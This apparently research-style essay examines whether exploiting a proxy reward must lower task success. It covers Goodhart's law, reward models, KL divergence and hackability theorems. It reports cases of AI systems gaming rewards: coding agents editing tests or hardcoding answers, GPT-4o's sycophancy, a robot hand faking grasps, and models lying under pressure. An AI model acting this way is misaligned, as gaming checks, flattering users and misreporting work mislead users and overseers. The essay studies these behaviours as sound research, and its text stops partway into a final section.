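# Whether exploiting a proxy reward must reduce task success

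## Rewards that stand in for the real goal

Developers train many AI systems by scoring the systems' outputs and adjusting the systems so that later outputs score higher. The score is rarely what the developers want. A company that wants a helpful assistant may train it on users' ratings, and one that wants working software may train on whether the code passes a set of tests. Such a score is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, which is how well an output serves the real goal. When the two differ, a system can raise its score without serving the goal any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, though they disagree about whether the term applies when performance on the real goal does not get worse.

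OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, which comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim and trained an agent to maximise it. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

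Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. Whether a proxy has an exploitable error therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the scoring formula. The problem also occurs outside video games. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, recorded cheating in 8 percent of runs by Gemini 4 Neon, a November 2026 model from Google DeepMind.

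### Policies and proxies

The boat agent learned a *policy*, a rule that turns an input into an output. Its input was the state of the game and its output was the boat's next movement. A language model is also a policy, which turns a prompt into a response. Because it chooses words partly at random, we can picture it as a table that lists the probability of each possible response to each prompt. Optimising the policy means shifting those probabilities toward responses with a higher reward.

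Developers use proxy rewards when they can't optimise for the real goal directly. Sometimes the goal is easy to recognise but rarely achieved. To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and return with it to the surface. Learning agents almost never do this, so a reward for winning alone would give them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore train them on the game's score, which counts smaller achievements such as killing monsters, collecting gold and descending a level. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Other goals, such as an appropriately polite tone, are hard to define exactly. Still others can be measured but are too expensive to measure thousands of times.

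Human ratings are the most direct substitute for a goal like helpfulness, but they can be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that human judges watched from a single viewpoint. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that this signal and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group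 of users who tried it before launch had liked it.

Having people rate every response in a long training run would be too slow and expensive, so developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict their judgements. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these comparisons, the reward model learns to score responses so that a larger gap between two scores means a higher chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. In the usual formula, equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point gap means about a 73 percent chance. The trained reward model can then score any number of new responses, including kinds that no person ever compared.

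Errors in a reward model can have trivial effects, such as a verbal habit that need not make an answer wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, from GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than similar answers that did not. The habit spread when OpenAI used some of those answers to train later models.

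In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a model of human preferences to assign rewards. A program can compare the final answer with a known solution, or run the code against *unit tests*, small checks that a given input produces the expected output. These checks are exact, but they cover only the final answer or the tested inputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a careful deduction earns the same reward as a lucky guess backed by invented reasoning if both reach the right answer.

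Medical or legal advice has no answer key of that kind. A common method is to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model judge whether a response meets each one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising an emergency call and 3 for naming the likely causes, and deduct 4 for recommending an unsafe dose of a drug. A response that advises the call, omits the causes and recommends the unsafe dose earns (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooks the unsafe dose, the same response earns 0.625.

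How good a judge a team can use depends partly on its budget. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that Claude Opus 4.6, one of their three reference judges, cost about $133 to grade 1,000 health tasks, one criterion at a time. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model that graded up to three criteria at once, cost 45 cents. At those rates, grading 96,000 responses would cost roughly $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. The team could not afford to train with its reference judges and used them only to evaluate the finished models.

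Training with a less accurate judge does not necessarily produce a worse model, however. Plesner and colleagues measured how well each cheaper judge agreed with the reference judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder health tasks, two judges both scored about 0.76. Training with one of them, Gemma 4 26B, gave some of the strongest results in the study, while training with the other, Qwen3 8B, left the model worse than it was at the start. The experiment did not identify which errors caused the difference, but the result is evidence against the idea that damage simply increases with the number of errors in the reward. Agreement is measured on a fixed set of responses, so it cannot show whether a policy will learn to produce the responses that the judge gets wrong.

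### Two ways to optimise

*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode describes how trainers prompt the model for responses, rate each one according to the reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The update changes the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and the next cycle starts from the changed model. A habit that was rare at first can therefore become dominant if it earns a little more reward each time it appears.

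In the variant Plesner and colleagues used, the training program compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards within that group, so only relative scores count. If a faulty judge adds the same undeserved bonus to every response, the bonus cancels out and doesn't affect what the model learns. But if the judge adds the bonus only to responses with a confident opening line, training makes such openings more common.

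*Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses from the same model, scores them with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. In a 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that even n = 4 significantly increased human preference for the answers of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. With n = 64, the method outperformed a version of WebGPT trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

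Best-of-n can choose a worse answer than the model would have given on a single try, because a search through 64 responses is more likely to turn up one that the proxy overrates. It leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot make the model less able. Reinforcement learning could lead to worse answers or make the model less able, because it changes the model itself.

### How far a policy has moved

To compare lighter and heavier optimisation, researchers measure how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting policy, usually with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is zero when both policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the optimised policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy seldom gave. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, averaged with the new probabilities as weights. With natural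 logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose a model initially answers a question "yes" and "no" equally often, and after training answers "yes" 90 percent of the time. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for "yes" and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for "no". The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. Weighting them by the new probabilities gives an average of 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. If the model always answered "yes" after training, the average would be 0.69 nats. If it had also started out answering "yes" only once in a thousand replies, the average would be 6.9 nats.

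For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated without an experiment. If no two responses tie, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000. This slow growth limits how far best-of-n can optimise the proxy in practice. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that in settings such as summarisation, it could typically reach around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to decline. Reaching the same divergence with best-of-n would require drawing about 60,000 responses for every answer.

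A policy's KL divergence from its starting point does not measure harm, though, and values from different methods are hard to compare. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for a similar change in reward. They also noted that a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Many developers still subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalise the policy for moving away from where it began.

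### Goodhart's law and the question it leaves open

The worry that a measure will fail under pressure is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Keith Hoskin gave the idea, now called Goodhart's law, its familiar form in 1996: once people make a measure their target, it stops measuring well. Marilyn Strathern popularised it the following year.

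In AI research, the saying has come to refer to a pattern in which the proxy reward keeps rising as optimisation continues, while the true reward rises at first and then falls. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern using a large reward model in place of human judges.

How optimising a proxy affects the real goal depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and how they relate to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sets out four possible outcomes in mathematical terms. In two of them the goal reaches its maximum, either while the proxy stays informative or, in what the paper calls the benign case, even though the correlation between proxy and goal fades away among the highest-scoring outputs. In the other two, the goal gets stuck below its maximum or falls to its minimum. Many people nonetheless read the curve as a law. Lambert writes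 in *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models with human feedback that "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it," and Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising against a score that compresses a richer goal. Neither Goodhart's law, a saying from monetary economics, nor a curve from one family of experiments can establish that this always happens.

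A falling curve of "true reward" may measure task success, ability or truthfulness, and any of these can fall without the others. The circling boat failed at the race, but its score does not show whether the same agent could have steered a full lap if the points had been elsewhere. A programming model might trick its tests and leave the software broken, or trick them and still write sound software. Another might do the work properly and then give a false account of how it did it. Must a system that exploits its proxy do worse at the real task, and if it does, has it lost the ability or only stopped using it?

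## What it would mean for exploitation to reduce task success

Suppose a programming model works through 100 bug reports. For each one, it changes the code, runs a set of tests and writes a note about what it did. Its reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Before training, it fixes 50 of the bugs. Training against the tests could change any of these without changing the others: how often the model games the tests, how many bugs it fixes, how many it is able to fix, how accurate its notes are, and whether the notes match what the model represents as true.

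### The quantities

An *exploit* is behaviour that earns proxy reward through an error or gap in the proxy, whether or not the model completes the task. If the tests wrongly reject a model's valid fix and the model edits them so that the fix passes, it has used an exploit and also fixed the bug. The number of exploits can therefore rise while the model still fixes 50 bugs, keeps all its abilities and mentions every edit in its notes.

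*Task success* is the share of attempts that accomplish the real task, according to a check that played no part in optimising the policy. Suppose the model starts to give up on long bug reports, records this in its notes, and now fixes 40 bugs instead of 50. Its task success has fallen, even though it has used no exploit, has written nothing false, and could still fix the other ten if someone told it to keep going.

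Any such check only approximates the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls true reward an idealisation and argues that a study should state what its independent evaluation measures. Researchers often call that evaluation the *gold reward*, and it can contain errors too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of programming problems whose tests are easy to cheat, hid up to ten test cases per problem from the agents. Three solutions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still passed every visible and hidden test with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem.

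*Capability* is what a policy can do when conditions or prompts bring it out, rather than what it does by default. If training leaves the model unable to repair Fortran programs, its capability has fallen, but this doesn't lower its success rate if none of the 100 reports involves Fortran.

Researchers use different criteria for when a model has a capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) credits a model with a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. Its test case is a model that learns to imitate a strong policy when the prompt contains a password and a weak policy when it doesn't. The model still has the strong ability when the password is missing. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead requires average performance over a range of prompts to stay above a baseline and survive small changes of wording. A password-locked model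 would usually fail that standard. The paper calls such an ability latent if prompting, or direct adjustment of the model's internal activity, can still bring it out, and absent if only further training could supply it.

A pass rate cannot show whether a model has lost an ability or now uses it less reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model that attempts ten tasks four times each and at first solves nine of them on every attempt. If it later solves six tasks every time and the other four never, it has lost the ability to solve three tasks. If it instead solves each of the nine on some attempts but none on all four, it can still solve all nine, only less reliably. Both cases can produce 24 successes in 40 attempts, a pass rate of 60 percent.

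*Truthfulness* is how accurate a policy's statements are, including those about its own work. *Honesty* is whether its statements match what it represents as true, even if it is mistaken. *Truthful AI* (2021) draws the same distinction between a system that mostly avoids stating falsehoods and one that avoids asserting what it does not believe. If the model copies an outdated list of affected versions from the bug tracker into its notes, the notes become less truthful, but the model is no less honest.

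The honesty of the model's notes can also change without changing how many are correct. Suppose the model expects ten fixes to fail, but five of them work. Five notes will be correct whether it writes "this fix fails" for all ten or "this fix works" for all ten, but in the second case every note contradicts the model's expectation.

This separation shows up in real models. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to make false statements, then established what the models believed by asking about the same facts several times in neutral terms. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Accuracy in this benchmark is about a model's beliefs, so it is closer to knowledge than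 to truthfulness in the sense used here.

### What counts as reward hacking

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether reward hacking hurts performance comes from how the term is defined. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, reserve it for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count true reward as poor when the optimised policy earns less of it than a *base policy*, such as the model before optimisation or a model of ordinary human behaviour. They also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour.

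Without the correlation condition, training a system on the exact opposite of the goal would count as reward hacking, though nobody would call that a proxy. Without the threshold, merely mediocre results would count. One of the team's examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of other vehicles. The goal is short journey times and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under typical human driving. After optimisation, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

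If this is what reward hacking means, then reward hacking lowers true reward by definition. Experiments can measure how often it happens and how large the drop is, but they cannot find a harmless case, because a case that didn't lower true reward wouldn't count as reward hacking.

Skalse and colleagues also define a weaker property that readers can easily mistake for a prediction of harm. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Imagine a household that cares equally about three rooms and a robot that earns proxy reward only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though it does half as much good, so the two rewards are hackable. But a robot that cleans all three rooms also gets the highest possible score. Their theorem that hackability is almost unavoidable, once every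 randomised policy is allowed, therefore shows only that optimising a proxy could reduce the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also observes that knowing a proxy is hackable isn't enough to predict whether the policy it produces will do well or badly.

Other researchers apply the term to single attempts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) count an attempt as hacking when it passes the tests but fails the task. Every hacked attempt is then a failure by definition, but the overall success rate could still rise or fall, because we can't tell from the label whether the model would have succeeded without the exploit.

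Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use a similar rule. They call a response a hack if it earns the reward with a loophole in place but fails once they remove the loophole. In one experiment, they put the correct answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. To detect copying, they replaced the number with a wrong one and checked whether the model's answer became wrong too. With the original number in place, a copied answer is correct. The team still treats it as a failure because their true reward also covers whether the reasoning is complete and sound, but it is a success for someone who only needs the answer.

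Broader definitions are based on what the system did, whatever the result. Dharna and colleagues describe reward hacking as an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward" and don't mention a fall in true reward. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can be both correct and exploitative. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues classed a run by Google's Gemini CLI as reward hacking because the agent had altered the test script, although its solution was also correct under the original script and the edit gained no extra reward. In other runs, Claude Code hardcoded the answers to a few test cases and still failed some of the visible tests, so the attempt to cheat didn't raise the proxy either.

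*Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests how well agents repair faults in computer systems, handles such cases by having a language model give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Runs above 0.3 count as attempts, which include searches for solution files that don't affect the outcome. Runs above 0.85 count as exploits, and exploits that also earn the reward count as successful. A typical successful exploit would be a temporary recovery that passes the checks in place of a lasting repair.

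Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, explains why a researcher might judge the act rather than its outcome. A rule against editing test files is unambiguous, and a researcher can set it before seeing any data, whereas a verdict on whether the final program is correct depends on who or what checks it. Agents in two of the experiment's conditions had also received a policy that prohibited particular acts whatever their outcome. Gomez therefore counted any hardcoded answer and any edit to the test files as reward hacking, and audited the edits separately. Of 95 runs with an edit, 70 ended in a correct solution and 10 in a wrong solution that passed the altered tests. The other 15 were wrong and did not pass, or were impossible to judge.

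The rule for what counts as exploitation can change a reported rate a great deal. In Gomez's baseline condition, agents hacked in 23.6 percent of 360 runs. Leaving out the 30 runs in which an agent edited the tests but solved the problem would lower this to 15.3 percent. On EvilGenie's 145 ordinary problems, Claude Code hardcoded test answers 2.1 percent of the time. In another 20.7 percent of cases it wrote a "heuristic solution", such as returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues class these as misbehaviour short of reward hacking. Counting them as hacking would make the rate more than ten times as high. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, declined to pool results across incompatible outcomes for this kind of reason. The definition of an exploit above doesn't mention whether the task fails, so that it leaves open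 whether exploitation lowers success.

### Two baselines

Whether task success has fallen also depends on what the trained policy is compared with. Comparing it with the *starting policy*, the model before optimisation against the proxy, shows whether training made the system worse. Comparing it with a *clean-training control*, the same training run with the exploitable error removed from the reward, shows how much the error itself reduced task success. Because training usually also teaches a model something useful, a policy can be better than it was at the start and still worse than it would have been without the error.

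Laidlaw and colleagues report figures for both comparisons in a small simulated garden. A robot earns true reward for the number of tomato plants it keeps watered. The proxy adds reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The base policy earned a true reward of 5.86, and training directly on the true reward gave 8.54. Training on the proxy without a penalty gave 2.35, a loss by either standard. Training on the proxy with a KL penalty, which discouraged actions that the base policy rarely chose, gave 6.33. This was 0.47 more than the base policy earned, but 2.21 less than training on the true reward gave.

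The sprinkler may not account for all of that shortfall, because the penalised run differed from the control in both its penalty and its reward. A well-matched control would have the same penalty. It is also possible to score higher than a control. With a different penalty, based on both the situations the robot reached and the actions it chose, training on the faulty proxy produced a score of 9.17, higher than training on the true reward.

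Wang, Joshi and colleagues also train a clean control, but they use it to decide which models to call hackers. A model counts as a hacker if it earns more reward with the loophole than the control earns without it. The two models are scored by different systems, so this comparison cannot show which is better at the task.

### How strong a claim "must" is

"Exploitation must reduce task success" can mean that every exploit reduces task success. One well-documented exploit that didn't reduce it is enough to refute this version of the claim.

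A more cautious version holds that success must fall once optimisation has gone far enough. An experiment that finds a harmless exploit early in training and then stops can't refute this, because success might have fallen later. Refuting it would require a proxy for which success levels off or keeps improving however hard one optimises. Supporting the claim is also difficult, because the timing of exploitation depends on much more than the proxy. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs in which small language models solved programming problems with a loophole in the reward, and recorded the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. That step depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. A model that hacked more often before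 training sometimes took longer to reach that step.

The weakest version is that exploitation usually reduces success. Testing this requires a representative sample of proxies, which published collections don't provide. Skalse and colleagues note that when Pan and colleagues built proxies for nine settings in 2022, optimisation led to reward hacking in five. Laidlaw and colleagues found a drop in success in all five of their environments when they trained without restraint, but three of those environments came from Pan's study, where reward hacking had already appeared.

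### The argument for an unavoidable cost

The intuition behind "must" is that time and effort spent on gaming the score are lost to the task. As an argument about success rates, it needs three premises:

1. An exploited attempt fails the real task.
2. Without the exploit, attempts of that kind would have succeeded often enough to matter.
3. Success on the remaining attempts does not rise enough to make up the loss.

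If all three are true, success falls. To see how much work each of them does, write the overall success rate as

S = h·s_h + (1 − h)·s_n

where h is the share of attempts that use an exploit, s_h is the success rate of those attempts and s_n is the success rate of the rest.

The earlier model fixes 50 of 100 bugs, and we assume that the tests initially pass exactly those 50 attempts. After some training, 40 of the 100 attempts are exploits that pass the tests without fixing the bug, so h = 0.4 and s_h = 0. Nothing else about the model has changed. Its success rate now depends on how many of those 40 bugs it would otherwise have fixed.

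If the model exploits the tests only on bugs it would have failed to fix, the other 60 attempts still include all 50 successes. Then s_n is 50/60, or 83 percent, and S = 0.6 × 0.83, which is 50 percent as before. The proxy pass rate is now 90 percent. If the exploits fall at random, half of the 60 remaining attempts succeed. S then drops to 30 percent, and the pass rate is 70 percent. At the opposite extreme, all 40 exploits replace attempts that would have worked.

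| Where the exploits fall | Task success | Proxy pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only on bugs the model would have failed to fix | 50% | 90% |
| At random | 30% | 70% |
| Only on bugs the model would have fixed | 10% | 50% |

In every row the pass rate exceeds the success rate by 40 points, the share of exploited attempts. The gap between the two rates therefore shows how much exploitation there is, but not by itself how much the exploitation reduced success. Discarding the exploited runs can also mislead. In the first row, it raises the success rate from 50 to 83 percent, although the model hasn't fixed any more bugs.

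To allow for changes in the remaining attempts, let c be the rate at which the exploited attempts would have succeeded without the exploit, and b the rate at which the others would have succeeded. Success falls exactly when

h(c − s_h) > (1 − h)(s_n − b).

The left side is the loss on exploited attempts, and the right side is the gain on the others. The first premise is that s_h is zero, the second is that c is well above zero, and the third is that the gain is too small to offset the loss.

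Exploited attempts that also accomplish the task would refute the first premise. In Gomez's audit, 70 of 95 runs that edited the test files had correct solutions, which puts s_h at about 74 percent for that kind of exploit. This result was more likely in that setting because the checkers on those problems were defective, so an agent with a valid solution might have had to change them to pass. Two Gemini models also accounted for 85 of the 95 edits. By contrast, a program that only looks up the expected answers does not solve the general problem. If researchers count an attempt as a hack only when it fails, the first premise is true by definition and the argument depends on the other two.

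The second premise would be false if the policy exploited only tasks that it could not do anyway. There is some reason to expect this, because when the tests accept correct work, replacing a success with an exploit earns no extra reward, as the last row of the table shows, while replacing a failure earns a full point. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that the model they used to generate training examples sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. But when the tests reject correct work, an honest success earns nothing and an exploit still earns reward. EvilGenie has nine problems with tests that reject correct work, and OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded answers in four of them, compared with one of the 145 ordinary problems. An exploit can also make a correct answer wrong. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a checker that accepted any negative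 number, and the models learned to reason as before and then put a minus sign in front of the result.

The direct test of the second premise is to measure how well a baseline policy does on the tasks where the trained policy used an exploit. The baseline can be the starting policy or a control from a clean training run, and the results can differ between them. For example, clean training might have taught the policy to fix a bug that the starting policy never fixed. Using an exploit on that task then leaves task success unchanged relative to the starting policy but reduces it relative to the control.

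As for the third premise, the same training that rewards exploits also rewards real solutions, so the remaining attempts may well improve. The premise would be false if the total success rate were at or above the baseline even though some exploited attempts failed that would otherwise have succeeded. The improvement has to be large, though. In the random case above, success on the other 60 attempts would have to rise from 50 to 83 percent to bring the total back to the baseline.

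If every exploited attempt fails, total success cannot exceed 1 − h, where h is the share of attempts that exploit the proxy, however often the other attempts succeed. Exploitation must therefore reduce task success once h is high enough, and this conclusion needs no other premise. The threshold depends on the policy's initial success rate. A policy that started at 50 percent must do worse than it did at the start once it exploits the proxy in more than half of its attempts, but one that started at 5 percent could exploit it in nine attempts out of ten and still double its success rate. Deng and colleagues sort attempts into correct, hacking and other, so at the training step where half are hacks, at most half can be correct. A policy that started at 60 percent must have become less successful by that step, while one that started at 20 percent may have improved.

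## What theorems about imperfect rewards do and do not prove

Success must fall if enough attempts exploit the proxy and fail the task, but it does not follow that optimisation will produce that many exploits. Some theorems about optimisation prove only that a higher proxy reward can come with a lower true reward. Others give conditions under which the true reward must fall. Recent work also shows that a wrong reward sometimes improves a policy faster than the correct one would.

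### Why a decline is almost always possible

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Whether a proxy is unhackable depends on which policies the robot or model could adopt.

The household values three rooms equally, at 1 point per clean room, and the proxy now gives the robot 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must always clean the same set of rooms, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. A higher proxy score means at least one more clean room among the attic and bedroom, which is enough to offset a dirty kitchen.

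A proxy can also leave out small differences in value and still be unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable over the eight policies. If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy points than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1) but fewer true points (2.5 versus 3).

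Randomised policies make the standard much harder to meet. In the earlier example, the three rooms are equally valuable and the proxy ignores the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A second robot cleans the whole house one day in six and otherwise does nothing, so on average it earns a proxy reward of 0.33 and a true reward of 0.5. The proxy ranks the second robot higher, although its true reward is half that of the first.

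The general proof uses the same kind of mixture. Suppose two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. We can match any other policy's proxy reward by choosing between these two at random in the right proportion, and we can match its true reward the same way. If the two proportions differ, a mixture halfway between them earns more than that policy on one reward and less on the other, which contradicts the assumption. For the kitchen robot, the proportions are zero and one third, and the idle robot is the mixture halfway between them.

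A proxy is unhackable over all randomised policies only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies with near-maximal proxy reward does not remove this limitation. But for a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists whenever the policies differ in behaviour.

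That makes a decline possible, but optimising a hackable proxy can also help. If a robot starts by cleaning only the kitchen and then fully maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy, its true reward rises from 1 point to at least 2.

The definition also counts pairs of policies that training would probably never reach. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would get a low proxy reward and a high true reward. The existence of such a policy makes the proxy hackable, even though it is no cause for concern.

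### When competition for resources forces a decline

The cleaning robot gained nothing by neglecting the kitchen, but if its battery lasted for only two rooms, it would have to do so to earn the full proxy reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this competition for a limited resource. The designer wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but a shared constraint limits how much of them can exist at once. The proxy rewards some attributes and omits at least one, and the optimiser raises the proxy reward as high as possible.

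If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on a rewarded one and increase the proxy reward. This need not be bad for the designer. If the battery lasts for two rooms and all three rooms are equally valuable, cleaning the attic and bedroom is as good as cleaning any other two.

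Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation service to show how harm can arise. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the two rewarded attributes, revenue and engagement, start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a true reward of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As resources move evenly toward the rewarded pair, the true reward rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the other two are zero. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

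Their main theorem gives conditions under which the true reward must fall below any given level. First, for every level, the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least that level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The compactness condition holds, for example, when extra units of each attribute bring less and less benefit for the resources they use, benefits and costs add up separately across attributes, and the marginal cost never approaches zero.

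Without diminishing returns, eliminating a valued attribute that the proxy omits can improve the true outcome. Suppose a news editor values each short article at 2 points and each long one at 1, and either takes an hour to produce. Maximizing a proxy that counts only short articles shifts all the hours spent on long articles to short ones, and the editor gains a point for each hour shifted.

A limit on how far things can fall also weakens the conclusion. In the recommendation example, the floor of zero makes the true reward end at 14.1 wherever it started, so a service that began at 12 would finish better off. Task success also has a floor, at 0 percent of attempts.

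To reduce task success, the exploit also has to use up something the task needs. An agent that edits a test file may need only a few lines to do so, leaving plenty of time to repair the program. Most of the test-editing runs in Gomez's audit ended with correct solutions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this point. If the optimiser keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy assigns the correct value to the rest, each gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in true reward.

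Their theorem also assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always earns more proxy reward. A reward of 1 for passing a set of tests doesn't meet this assumption, because once the program passes, sacrificing readability earns nothing more. However, the reward doesn't penalize unreadable code either.

Finally, the result assumes that the designer leaves the proxy unchanged. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement yield seven times as much true reward per unit of the shared budget as diversity and well-being do, so rewarding them makes sense. This advantage disappears when all four reach 5, and the designer should then stop or choose another proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy often enough guarantees improvement while such differences remain, provided the optimiser wastes no resources. If the optimiser could destroy much diversity for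 a negligible gain in revenue, only switching it off immediately would guarantee a result.

### Why the true reward can rise before it falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. In a small decision problem, we can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases in a fixed direction through it.

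An optimiser starting inside the solid moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards increase. When the optimiser reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one. With more optimisation, it can reach more faces, and the true reward may start to fall at each turn.

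In experiments with small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3 percent of cases. This figure depends on the mix of environments and proxies tested, so it does not estimate how often the same fall would occur with language models. It also includes cases in which the final policy was still better than the starting one.

The geometry gives a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the two directions differ by at most an angle θ, the optimiser should stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its maximum. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum. Until that point, no true reward within θ of the proxy can have fallen.

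The rule prevented every decline in the experiments but lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates the angle.

### What a perfect optimiser would need to know

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion about a much more capable agent, which knows its environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

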